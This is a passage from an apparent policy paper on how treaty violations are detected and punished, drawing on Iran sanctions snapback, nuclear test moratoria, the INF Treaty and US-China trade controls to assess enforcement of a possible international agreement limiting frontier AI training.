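1. Any country taking part in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". No inspector, court or majority had to agree.
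2. The notice started a 30-day clock, and the Council had to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
3. If the Council adopted the resolution, which took nine of the fifteen votes and no veto, the sanctions stayed lifted.
4. If it did not, six earlier resolutions came back into force when the 30 days ran out.

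Suppose Britain gave notice and Russia wanted to protect Iran. Russia could vote for a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, but Britain could veto it, and the sanctions would return. Russia's own veto would be useless, because it could only block the resolution Russia wanted. Refusing to vote would not help either, since the sanctions would return unless the Council adopted the resolution.

In the earlier model, the rule brought s, the chance that a penalty follows a finding, close to 1, at least on paper. Any one participant could make the finding. However, a country could restore only all of the sanctions or none of them, which made the rule a poor response to small violations.

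John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, objected that other countries could use the snapback precedent to get around an American veto. Sievers and Daws answer that the Council could adopt such a rule only if none of its five permanent members vetoed it. An AI agreement could use snapback against the United States or China only if both had agreed beforehand to be subject to it.

### The American exit and the finding of June 2025

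Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly verified that Iran was complying. He argued that the deal was too weak and ignored Iran's missiles and its part in regional wars. The United States reimposed sanctions, and most foreign companies left Iran to avoid losing access to the American market. Iran kept to the deal's limits for about a year and then began to exceed them.

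This also weakened snapback, because Iran was already suffering much of the economic damage that snapback would cause. The remaining penalty, C, was therefore smaller. As with Iraq in the 1990s, complying had not spared Iran from sanctions.

The three European governments started the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not use snapback. The United States tried to use it that August, arguing in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020) that although it had left the deal, it kept its rights under the Council's resolution, which named it as a participant. Almost all the other Council members disagreed, and the attempt failed. Snapback was automatic only if the Council accepted that the country giving notice had the right to do so.

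From 2021 Iran enriched some uranium to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. It also failed to explain uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran had violated its inspection agreement (UN Geneva, 2025). The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), mainly concerned Iran's refusal since 2019 to account for material from a secret programme that had ended in the early 2000s. The board also noted that no other country without nuclear weapons was producing highly enriched uranium. It did not conclude that Iran was building a bomb, and American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not. Iran responded to the vote by announcing a new enrichment plant.

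### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked the next day. It had prepared for months, so the board's vote did not cause the attack, though it helped Israel justify it. The United States joined on 22 June, and the fighting lasted twelve days in all. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Security Council had not authorised any attack, so this was hardly treaty enforcement in the legal sense. A government deciding whether to break a treaty would still have to consider the risk of such an attack.

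Bombing nuclear sites had a mixed record before 2025. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Saddam Hussein then started a larger programme in secret. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria does not seem to have built another. Syria had depended on one unfinished building, whereas Iran had several plants, thousands of trained people and a stock of uranium that it could move.

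That stock included about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's usual measure if enriched further. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* describes this material as probably intact but out of reach because of the strikes. Inspectors tracked it until the attack but have not returned to the bombed sites since. The strikes therefore delayed Iran's programme but also lowered p, the chance of detecting what Iran did next. An attack on an AI data centre could fail in a similar way, since a developer can copy a trained model much more easily than Iran can move uranium.

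### Snapback in practice

Snapback was due to expire in October 2025, according to FDD (2020), an American think tank critical of the deal. On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany gave notice that they were invoking it. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran worked with inspectors again, addressed the concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. On 19 September only four of the fifteen Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, while nine voted against and two abstained, so the resolution failed without a veto (United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). The sanctions returned on 27 September.

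The procedure worked as intended and took 30 days. But the Europeans started it only six years after Iran first exceeded the limits, and the approaching deadline strongly influenced when they acted.

Russia and China did not accept the result. Russia told the Council that there were no legal grounds for snapback, and China blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal. Both maintain that the UN sanctions on Iran have ended. A panel of experts was supposed to monitor the restored sanctions, but the Council had to choose the panel's members by consensus and never did. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate (Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). They also opposed reviving the committee that would oversee the sanctions (Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions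 committee*).

The sanctions remain in force, as i24NEWS's *United Nations* (2026) noted after the veto. So snapback could restore a legal duty without a Russian or Chinese vote, but it could not make either country fulfil it. This matters because China buys most of Iran's oil.

### War and stalled inspections in 2026

Pressure continued to reduce inspectors' access. In November 2025 the IAEA's board urged Iran to cooperate, and Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). On 28 February 2026, during negotiations, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June stopped the heaviest fighting, but both sides have since launched more strikes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran*.

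The IAEA's board had put off reporting its June 2025 finding to the Security Council. In a joint statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026), the United States and the three European countries said that the board had repeatedly given Iran more time without getting better cooperation. On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran, with eight abstentions (Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*). By then the United States had bombed Iran in two separate years, so the referral could add little.

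In November the IAEA was also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the year before but never let the agency inspect (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). Iran told the agency that talks about monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats (the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)). This is a convenient excuse, but Iran has some reason to think that inspectors' reports could help its enemies choose targets. In early December, talks with Washington were stalled and the United States was blockading Iranian ports (ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026)).

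### Whether the responses worked

Whether a response came, whether it hurt and whether it changed anyone's behaviour are separate questions, though people often merge them when they say that enforcement worked or failed. The dates help answer the first question.

| | North Korea | Iran before the 2015 deal | Iran since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1992 | 2002 | 2019 |
| Official finding | April 1993 | September 2005 | June 2025 |
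| First UN sanctions | October 2006 | December 2006 | September 2025 |
| Return to compliance | Partial, 1994 to 2002 | Largely, 2016 to 2019 | None by December 2026 |

North Korea and Iran faced a response every time, but the UN took between four and fourteen years to impose sanctions. Under the harshest measures, North Korea lost most of its legal exports, and Iran lost oil income, its main enrichment plants and many of its leaders. These punishments went well beyond anything the Soviet Union or Syria suffered for breaking a treaty.

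The damage did not reliably restore compliance. The periods of best compliance followed two bargains that gave the violator benefits in return, and both ended after the United States stopped providing those benefits. North Korea had already cheated when this happened in 2002, but the IAEA was still confirming Iran's compliance when the United States stopped in 2018. Miller (2019), a Dartmouth political scientist who studies nuclear proliferation, recommends making sanctions relief prompt and meaningful, if necessary by lifting sanctions imposed for other reasons. That is difficult for a country whose next president may reverse the policy. A reviewer in a roundtable published by ISSF, an international security forum, thought Trump's exit from the Iran deal showed how tempting it is to abandon a commitment made by the other political party.

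It is too early to know what lesson other governments will draw from the wars of 2025 and 2026. A government considering a nuclear programme may look at Iran and decide that starting one is too dangerous. But a government that has already started may notice that the United States bombed Iran, which had no nuclear weapon, and has not attacked North Korea since it got one. It could reasonably conclude that it should finish quickly and in secret.

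### The governments that never started

North Korea and Iran are also a biased sample, because governments deterred by the threat of sanctions never face them. Those that do are mostly the ones that wanted the weapons badly or had little to lose.

Suppose twenty governments consider building a bomb, and fifteen drop the idea when threatened with sanctions. The other five go ahead, and sanctions stop one of them. A study of only the sanctioned countries would find a success rate of one in five. Counting the fifteen that gave up when threatened raises the rate to sixteen in twenty. That may be too high, because some of the fifteen might have given up anyway. If ten would have, sanctions or the threat of them made the difference in six of the other ten cases.

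In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller found that since the late 1970s, when American laws made the threat of sanctions credible, sanctions have failed to halt existing nuclear weapons programmes but have deterred other states from starting their own. He argues that this deterrence helped reduce the rate at which states sought the bomb. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), he adds that civilian nuclear programmes attract monitoring, which makes a weapons effort more likely to be detected, and leave a country more vulnerable to sanctions.

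Julia MacDonald, one of several reviewers in the ISSF roundtable, called his evidence on sanctions convincing. Other things also discouraged governments from seeking the bomb, including American military protection and the spread of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and their effects are hard to separate from those of sanctions. Still, the argument fits South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s. It also helps to explain North Korea, which traded so little with the United States that it had little to lose from American sanctions.

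Miller's findings support Iklé's argument more strongly than the histories of North Korea and Iran do on their own. But the threat Miller describes came from a superpower and worked mainly on countries that needed its trade or protection. It also worked before those countries had invested much in a weapon, whereas the United States and China already have large and valuable AI programmes.

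## Readiness to resume: nuclear tests, banned missiles and AI training

The sanctions on North Korea and Iran depended on many governments to enforce them. A party to a treaty can also respond to a violation alone, by restarting whatever the treaty restricts. It needs no Security Council vote, and it can do this even when the violator is a superpower. But it has to restart in time, which depends on its readiness to resume, meaning the people, equipment and plans it has kept for the purpose. The United States learned this in 1961, when it had to resume nuclear testing at short notice.

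### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the date for the talks but not the moratorium, and Soviet tests continued until 3 November. After that neither country tested for almost three years.

The moratorium consisted of separate public statements, so a government that resumed testing might break its word but would not violate a treaty. No inspectors checked compliance. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. Khrushchev said that the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western powers did.

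The Soviet Union exploded the first bomb of its new test series on 1 September 1961. The foreword to William Ogle's official history, *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), reports 45 tests in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton. One was the largest bomb ever exploded. A series like that takes months to prepare, and the Soviets had done so in secret while their diplomats negotiated in Geneva.

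On 5 September 1961, President Kennedy ordered nuclear testing to resume, but only "in the laboratory and underground, with no fallout" (*Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, 1961). The first new American test, a small one, took place in Nevada on 15 September, two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing.

Testing in the atmosphere took much longer. Until 10 October neither the Pentagon nor the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the weapons, had permission even to plan such tests. The first took place near Christmas Island in the Pacific on 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviets resumed testing and more than five months after they finished.

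Part of that delay was political. Kennedy disliked adding to the fallout, and in March 1962 he was still offering to cancel the Pacific tests if Moscow signed a properly verified ban before they began. But there were technical difficulties too. According to the foreword to Ogle's history, the United States had dismantled most of its test facilities in Nevada and the Pacific, and the return to testing was "technically agonizing, operationally painful, and economically very costly".

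In a televised address, the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy said the Soviet tests had produced enough data to keep Soviet laboratories busy for two or three years but had not given the Soviets nuclear superiority. The tests had also brought the number of Soviet tests of about a megaton or more to 30, compared with 20 by the United States before the moratorium. He worried most about a second Soviet series before the Americans had caught up. One round of tests could not settle the competition, so the American response, though late, still came in time.

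The prospect of that response had not deterred Khrushchev. He had said in 1960 that if one country broke the moratorium, others would be "forced to take the same road". *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes pressure on him from the Soviet military, and he resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. He presumably preferred both sides testing to neither side testing. A purely restorative threat has little effect on a government with that preference.

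### A promise to stay ready

In his March 1962 address, Kennedy promised never again to offer a testing moratorium without inspections. Some people had suggested trying another one while keeping the United States constantly ready to test. Kennedy replied that the best scientists would not stay focused on an experiment that might never happen, and that large laboratories could not stand by indefinitely in case another country cheated. He said his administration had studied the idea and found it "impossible of execution".

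Eighteen months later Kennedy made a quite similar promise when he sought support for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, which still allowed tests underground. Burr and Montford think that opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have doomed the treaty in the Senate, and the Chiefs attached conditions to their support. The resulting promises, known as the safeguards, were that the United States would keep testing underground, maintain strong weapons laboratories, improve its means of detecting violations, and stay ready to test in the atmosphere again.

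In his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), Kennedy promised "a posture of readiness to resume testing" in the environments where the treaty banned it, and reserved the right to do so "forthwith" if the Soviet Union cheated. In a message about the treaty, he also listed this readiness among the protections against secret Soviet tests.

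The promise was easier to keep than it would have been in 1962, because the treaty let scientists continue to design weapons and explode them underground, which kept the laboratories staffed. Underground testing did not keep them fully ready for atmospheric tests, which also require aircraft, ships, rockets and remote islands. By 1985, according to the foreword to Ogle's history, it sustained only a small fraction of what resuming atmospheric tests would need.

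In 1965 the United States became able to start dropping test bombs from aircraft within two months of an order. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Nevada Operations Office Planning Directive for Off-Continent Activities* (1970) describes how this readiness declined as budgets came under pressure and planners became more interested in high-altitude tests of missile-defence warheads, which were harder to stage. In October 1969 the Commission and the Pentagon agreed to spend less and accept a slower restart. They cut contractor support by about half, ended their joint exercises and stopped maintaining a stock of rockets for collecting samples from explosions. New instruments would stay at the prototype stage until somebody ordered testing to resume.

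By September 1970 officials expected to need five or six months to prepare for the first tests of new devices and 12 to 14 months for the high-altitude tests. They had disposed of most of the vehicles and construction equipment in Hawaii and on Johnston Atoll, so they would have to buy or borrow much of what they needed. The Joint Chiefs still reported in 1977 that support for the readiness safeguard was adequate.

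It is hard to tell whether any of this deterred the Soviet Union. It never returned to atmospheric testing, but it could still test underground, and fallout had become unpopular almost everywhere. It also kept to the ban after American readiness had declined, which suggests that readiness was not the main reason.

Underground testing eventually stopped too. The last American nuclear explosion before the current debate about resuming was in September 1992. In 1996 the United States signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the Senate has not approved it. In 2017 the agency responsible for American warheads estimated that a simple underground test would take six to ten months to prepare, a fully instrumented one two to three years, and a test for a new kind of weapon about five years.

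In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He said that Russia and China were testing in secret, which both denied. A few days later his energy secretary said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions, which leaves the American position rather unclear. The president has claimed the right to resume testing, but his order did not by itself shorten the preparations for it.

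### The INF Treaty and the Russian missile

The United States prepared more carefully before it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The 1987 treaty banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whatever warhead they carried. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, and inspections ended in 2001.

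Russia later developed a ground-launched cruise missile called the 9M729. The treaty let countries test sea-launched and air-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land, even at long range. According to American intelligence, Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each kind of test looked legal on its own, but together they let Russia develop a missile that the treaty banned.

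The Obama administration raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and publicly declared a violation in July 2014. Russia denied it. After the Americans named the missile in 2017, Russia acknowledged it existed but insisted its range was just under the limit. It also accused the United States of violating the treaty, mainly because, in its view, American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. By early 2017 American officials believed Russia had begun to deploy the 9M729.

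That December the Trump administration restricted exports to two Russian companies involved in the missile and announced that it was starting research on its own ground-launched missile in the banned range. The research was legal because the treaty banned production and flight tests but not research. The administration offered to stop if Russia returned to compliance. It was using readiness as a bargaining tool, much as some of Reagan's advisers had hoped to use missile defence research in the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

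Russia kept the missile that the United States said violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. In December 2018 the United States declared a material breach, which Reagan had never done over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. Two months later it gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. On 18 August the United States launched a cruise missile from the ground on an island off California. It flew more than 500 kilometres, a range the treaty had banned for ground-launched missiles.

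That first test came 16 days after the treaty ended but more than five years after the finding. A usable weapon was still years away, since the US Army did not receive its first battery of launchers for such missiles until late 2022. The pattern was similar in 1961, when the United States carried out a small underground test within two weeks but needed months for the tests it really wanted.

Whether leaving the treaty punished Russia or freed it depends on how much Russia valued the treaty. Russian leaders had complained about it for years, and in 2007 Vladimir Putin said that it no longer served Russian interests, because several countries closer to Russia than to the United States were acquiring missiles that Russia could not have. In 2019 Russia already had the 9M729 in service, the United States had nothing equivalent, and NATO announced that it did not intend to put new land-based nuclear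 missiles in Europe. At first, then, Russia lost very little and no longer had to pretend to comply.

The consequences grew in 2024, when the United States sent one of its new launchers to the Philippines and announced with Berlin that it planned to station long-range conventional missiles in Germany from 2026. Moscow objected strongly, as one would expect, since the Soviet Union had given up far more missiles than the United States to get such weapons out of Europe. But Russia had also used its freedom to build such missiles, and in November 2024 it fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile at Ukraine. In August 2025 it said it would no longer observe its self-declared limits on deploying missiles of this kind.

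For at least five years, the withdrawal did more to free Russia than to punish it. American officials had another reason to leave, since China, which had never joined the treaty, had built a large arsenal of missiles in the banned range. The withdrawal may therefore have made sense for the United States even though it did not bring Russia back into compliance. The Krasnoyarsk case ended differently partly because Moscow wanted to keep the ABM Treaty and could do so by giving up the radar.

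### How quickly an AI developer could catch up

A party to an AI agreement could make the same kind of threat by promising to train forbidden models itself if its rival does. To do so, it would need enough chips in one place, staff who know how to manage very large training runs, and saved models to continue training from. Developers routinely save copies of a model as they train it, so they don't have to start again after a fault.

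Readiness should be easier to maintain for AI than it was for nuclear tests. Chip owners can earn money by running existing models for customers. If the agreement allows training below a certain size, engineers can also keep practising, much as weapons scientists did by testing underground. A ban on research would remove much of this advantage.

An invented example shows how much readiness matters. Suppose an agreement forbids states A and B to train a particular kind of model, which would take either of them 12 months. A has already made its preparations in secret, as the Soviet Union had in 1961, and starts training at once. B detects the violation after three months and takes another two to check the evidence and decide what to do. It then needs time to restart. The number of months by which B finishes after A is

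time to detect + time to decide + time to restart − B's lead at the beginning.

Two of the restart times in the table come from *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of one using a gigawatt of power would take 12 months. The last two columns use the same paper's estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

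| B's readiness | Time to restart | B level with A at the start | B seven months ahead | B seven months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, staff and saved models ready | 1 month | 6 months late | 1 month early | 13 months late |
| Chips dispersed, quick rebuilding | 4 months | 9 months late | 2 months late | 16 months late |
| Large data centre to build | 12 months | 17 months late | 10 months late | 24 months late |

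Whether B is too late depends on how long A must have the model to itself before it gains an advantage that B cannot undo. If A needs eight months and the two start from the same position, B is in time in the first row but not in the second. If A needs only three months, B is too late even with everything ready. In the third row, A finishes in month 12, but B cannot begin training until month 17.

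Readiness also matters more to the country that is behind. The United States could tolerate some delay if it still had its present lead when the violation began, while China would have to catch up. But a cap on training might let China close the gap during the agreement, eliminating the American advantage.

AI progress may also speed up as models do more of the research. Suppose A's newer models let it do the last six months of work in three. A then finishes in month 9, the month B restarts in the second row. If B's research speeds up in the same way, B still finishes nine months after A, but it has no chance to influence events before A has the model.

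Even if B were perfectly ready to resume, it would still spend five months detecting the violation and deciding how to respond. The two months assumed for the decision are optimistic, given that the United States took five years to leave the INF Treaty after declaring that Russia had violated it.

Notice periods could add to the delay. Finke recommends allowing parties to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, based on the time an outside country would need to build a data centre. That would be reasonable for a foreseeable threat, but if B had to wait out the notice before restarting, it would finish ten months late in the best case for two level states. A party could instead suspend the agreement over a material breach, but the Vienna Convention normally requires three months' notice for suspension, except when there is special urgency. An AI agreement would have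 to allow immediate suspension if readiness to resume were its main deterrent.

### Readiness and breakout time

Everything that would help B to restart would also help A to cheat. Diplomats use the term "breakout time" for how long a state would need, after abandoning a treaty's limits, to produce what the limits were meant to prevent. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was meant to keep the time Iran would need to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb at about a year, up from two or three months before the deal. Only Iran had to accept those limits, so lengthening its breakout time did not weaken anyone else's ability to respond. In an AI agreement between rivals, both would have a breakout time, so lengthening it for both would also slow a response to cheating.

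Suppose instead that A has not prepared in secret and needs as long as B to assemble its chips. B detects A's preparations after three months and again takes two to decide. If each side needs one month to get ready, A finishes in month 13 and B in month 18. If each needs 12 months, they finish in months 24 and 29. B finishes five months after A in both cases, but low readiness gives the governments almost a year longer to negotiate, impose sanctions or persuade A to stop.

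So if each state could be sure how ready the other was, both would do better to keep their readiness low. The danger is that one dismantles its facilities while the other secretly stays ready. Chips and buildings are fairly hard to hide, but a saved model is a set of files that fits on ordinary disks, and inspectors could never be certain they had found every copy. An agreement also can't make engineers forget how to train a model. The parties could therefore lengthen the part of breakout time that depends on hardware much more reliably than the rest.

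Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider this choice for a proposed security processor that would sit alongside each AI chip. In one kind of agreement, the processor would only provide evidence of what the chip had done. A state that caught a rival cheating could immediately switch its own chips to forbidden work, so the cheater would gain little by going first. But if the agreement collapsed, both states would have huge numbers of unrestricted chips for a sudden and dangerous race.

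In the other kind, the processor would refuse to run forbidden training, and nobody could change the rules alone. This would prevent a sudden race, but a state that found a flaw in the processor could disable the restrictions on its own chips, and its rival might need a long time to do the same.

Aarne and Petrie think the first kind of agreement would probably be more stable, unless breaking the rules for a few hours could bring a decisive advantage, which they did not consider very plausible in 2025. Their conclusion depends on governments responding almost as soon as they detect a violation. Unlocked chips make that possible, but governments themselves took years to respond in the Krasnoyarsk and INF Treaty cases, and faster equipment would not have helped.

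### Would a state carry out the threat?

Many supporters of an AI agreement want one because they think a race to build the most powerful systems could end in disaster, such as a war or a loss of control over the systems. A government that believes this seems to be making an odd threat when it promises to answer a violation by racing, because it would be doing the thing it fears most, an extreme form of self-deterrence.

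The usual reply is that the disaster would harm the cheater as well, so neither side has a reason to start. Aarne and Petrie express this in a simple model with two states. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. If one cheats, the other finds out and races too. Winning the race is worth V, the chance that the race ends in disaster is d, and the chance that the first to cheat wins if there is no disaster is w. Losing the race and suffering a disaster both count as zero. Cheating pays only if

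V × (1 − d) × w > 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, a state gains by cheating only if its chance of winning is above 74 per cent. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56 per cent. Quick detection and a quick restart keep the cheater's chance of winning close to 50 per cent, so readiness to resume makes cheating less attractive.

The model is also a partial answer to the objection that restorative measures deter weakly. Khrushchev found a return to testing acceptable in 1961, but a return to an AI race would be a loss to any state that thinks the race is dangerous, even without an added penalty.

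*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) goes further and suggests that an agreement on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at almost everything, would need little enforcement. It describes a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In the paper's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other is holding back is more than one in nine, so verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

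That result depends heavily on the values assumed. A government that expected to win a race safely would not accept that winning alone was worth only a fifth as much as restraint. Both sides also have to believe that a race is dangerous. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a state that values winning at 1.5 and thinks cheating would give it a 70 per cent chance of winning complies if it puts the risk of disaster at 10 per cent, because cheating is then worth 0.95. If it puts the risk at 2 per cent, cheating is worth 1.03 and it cheats. Its rival's fear of disaster does not deter it, and may encourage it to think that the rival will not race.

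Treating defeat and disaster as equally bad is also a problem. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather be conquered by other humans than destroyed by AI, and that cheating may then be more tempting. The same preference can make the threat to resume less believable. Suppose losing is worth 0.3 instead of zero and winning is still worth 1.5. Suppose also that a race has a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster, while a single developer that can take its time has a 20 per cent chance, and that the cheater's head start is long enough for it to win nine out of ten races that avoid disaster.

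The injured state's expected value is 0.21 if it resumes and 0.24 if it lets the cheater go ahead alone, so it does slightly better by doing nothing. The cheater can make the same calculation. It would get only 0.69 from a race, less than the 1 it gets by complying, but if it expects no response, it can expect 1.2 from cheating.

Now suppose the injured state can restart sooner, so that the cheater would win only 70 per cent of the time. Resuming is then worth 0.33 to the injured state, which is better than doing nothing, and the cheater would get 0.57 from the race. The threat to resume becomes believable, and the cheater no longer gains by cheating. Greater readiness can thus make a government more willing to respond, as well as faster, because it has more reason to try if it has a reasonable chance of catching up.

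Some governments may not need that encouragement. Katzke and Futerman describe an American government that sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back. It regards a Chinese superintelligence as no better than losing control, so it would choose to build. If it caught China with a secret project, its 20 per cent estimate would rise sharply, giving it a much stronger reason to race. A government that ranks defeat alongside extinction can make a very believable threat to resume, but it might also break the agreement on a false alarm.

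A state could also resume in stages. Kennedy began with small underground tests, and the Trump administration spent more than a year on permitted research before it left the INF Treaty. The injured party to an AI agreement might gather its chips openly, or raise its own training limit by a fixed amount for each month the violation continued. These steps are less dangerous than an all-out race, so a cautious government is more likely to take them, and it can reverse them if the cheater stops. They would suit a small or doubtful violation. But if a secret training run were already several months old, going slowly would use up the time that readiness was meant to save.

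## Economic interdependence and the cost of punishing China or the United States

A government that catches a rival training a forbidden AI model could cut off trade instead of training one itself. The United States could stop selling chips to China, and China could stop selling the United States metals that American factories need. This is less dangerous than an AI race, but it would cost the punishing country money and invite retaliation, and fear of both may stop it from acting. Washington and Beijing have been restricting and threatening to restrict each other's supplies since April 2025, which gives some evidence of how much economic damage each will accept.

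### Chokepoints

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how states can use trade ties as a weapon. Global networks tend to grow unevenly, so a large share of the world's payments or data passes through a few hubs. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over it and the domestic institutions to use that authority. It can monitor what passes through, which may help it detect misconduct, and it can shut an opponent out, which the paper calls the chokepoint effect. One case study is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) quotes Farrell and Newman's view that a state in this position can "deter unwanted actions".

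In the earlier model, a chokepoint raises C, the penalty for a violation. But cutting off trade usually hurts both sides, so close economic ties can also lower r, the probability of a response. Suppose a state would gain 2 by cheating and its partner is certain to notice. The partner can cut off trade, which costs each of them the same amount, but will do so only if it values the agreement more than the trade. The cheater thinks the agreement's value to its partner is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 10.

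| Loss to each side if trade stops | Probability of a response | Expected value of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −1.6 |
| 9 | 0.1 | +0.9 |

When there is little trade, the cheater expects a response but can easily bear it. When there is a lot of trade, the penalty would be severe, but the cheater doubts that its partner would impose it. In this example, a moderate amount of trade deters cheating best, and cheating becomes worthwhile once each side would lose more than 8.

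When economic ties are lopsided, so that the cheater would lose 9 and its partner only 3, the probability of a response is 0.7 and the expected value of cheating is −5.7. South Korea and Taiwan were in roughly this position in the 1970s, when the United States pressed them to give up their nuclear plans.

### The confrontation of 2025

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. China's strongest leverage is its supply of rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in cars, missiles and data centre equipment. According to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, China mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, refined 91 per cent and made 94 per cent of the most common type of strong magnet.

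On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced large new tariffs, China began requiring licences for exports of seven heavy rare earths and magnets containing them. The IEA reports that exports fell sharply in April and May. Some carmakers had to cut or temporarily stop production, according to the agency's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment*. S&P Global reports that China relaxed some of the restrictions in July after American pressure.

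The next round began on 30 September, when the US Commerce Department published the affiliates rule. The department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. A listed company could get around this by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. The new rule extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed ones, including a firm owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another.

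China responded on 9 October with much wider controls on rare earths. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61*, translated by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, applied them to some goods made outside China from Chinese materials. According to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, a foreign product needed a Chinese licence if rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value. *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025), by the law firm Jones Day, explains that officials would review each application for materials used in advanced chips or in AI with possible military uses.

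Some of the controls applied at once, but those on foreign-made goods were to start on 1 December. Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2025), noted that their terms resembled the American rules on foreign goods with American content. China already dominated the market, and it had now built the legal machinery that Farrell and Newman considered necessary to exploit that position.

Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff the next day. On 30 October he and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms. The United States cut its tariffs by 10 percentage points and suspended the affiliates rule and its measures against Chinese shipping for a year. China suspended the October controls and its retaliatory tariffs, and agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies.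 It also promised to buy 12 million tonnes of American soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years.

China also promised general licences for rare earths, which the White House called the "de facto removal" of earlier controls. But the April licensing system remained, so China could still slow deliveries.

China mostly conceded measures it had adopted in retaliation, while the United States gave up a rule it had introduced for national security reasons. Bloomberg's *US Delays 50% Sanctions Rule for China's Rare-Earth Reprieve* (2025) described the suspension of the affiliates rule and the postponement of the rare-earth controls as parts of one agreement. China had put enough economic pressure on Washington that it suspended the rule after about six weeks. However, the rule was new, and a government would find it much harder to give up a lead in AI.

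The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the affiliates rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless the government extended the pause. As with the snapback of sanctions on Iran, the penalty would return if nobody acted, but on a fixed date, whether or not China had kept its promises.

### The Salt Typhoon sanctions

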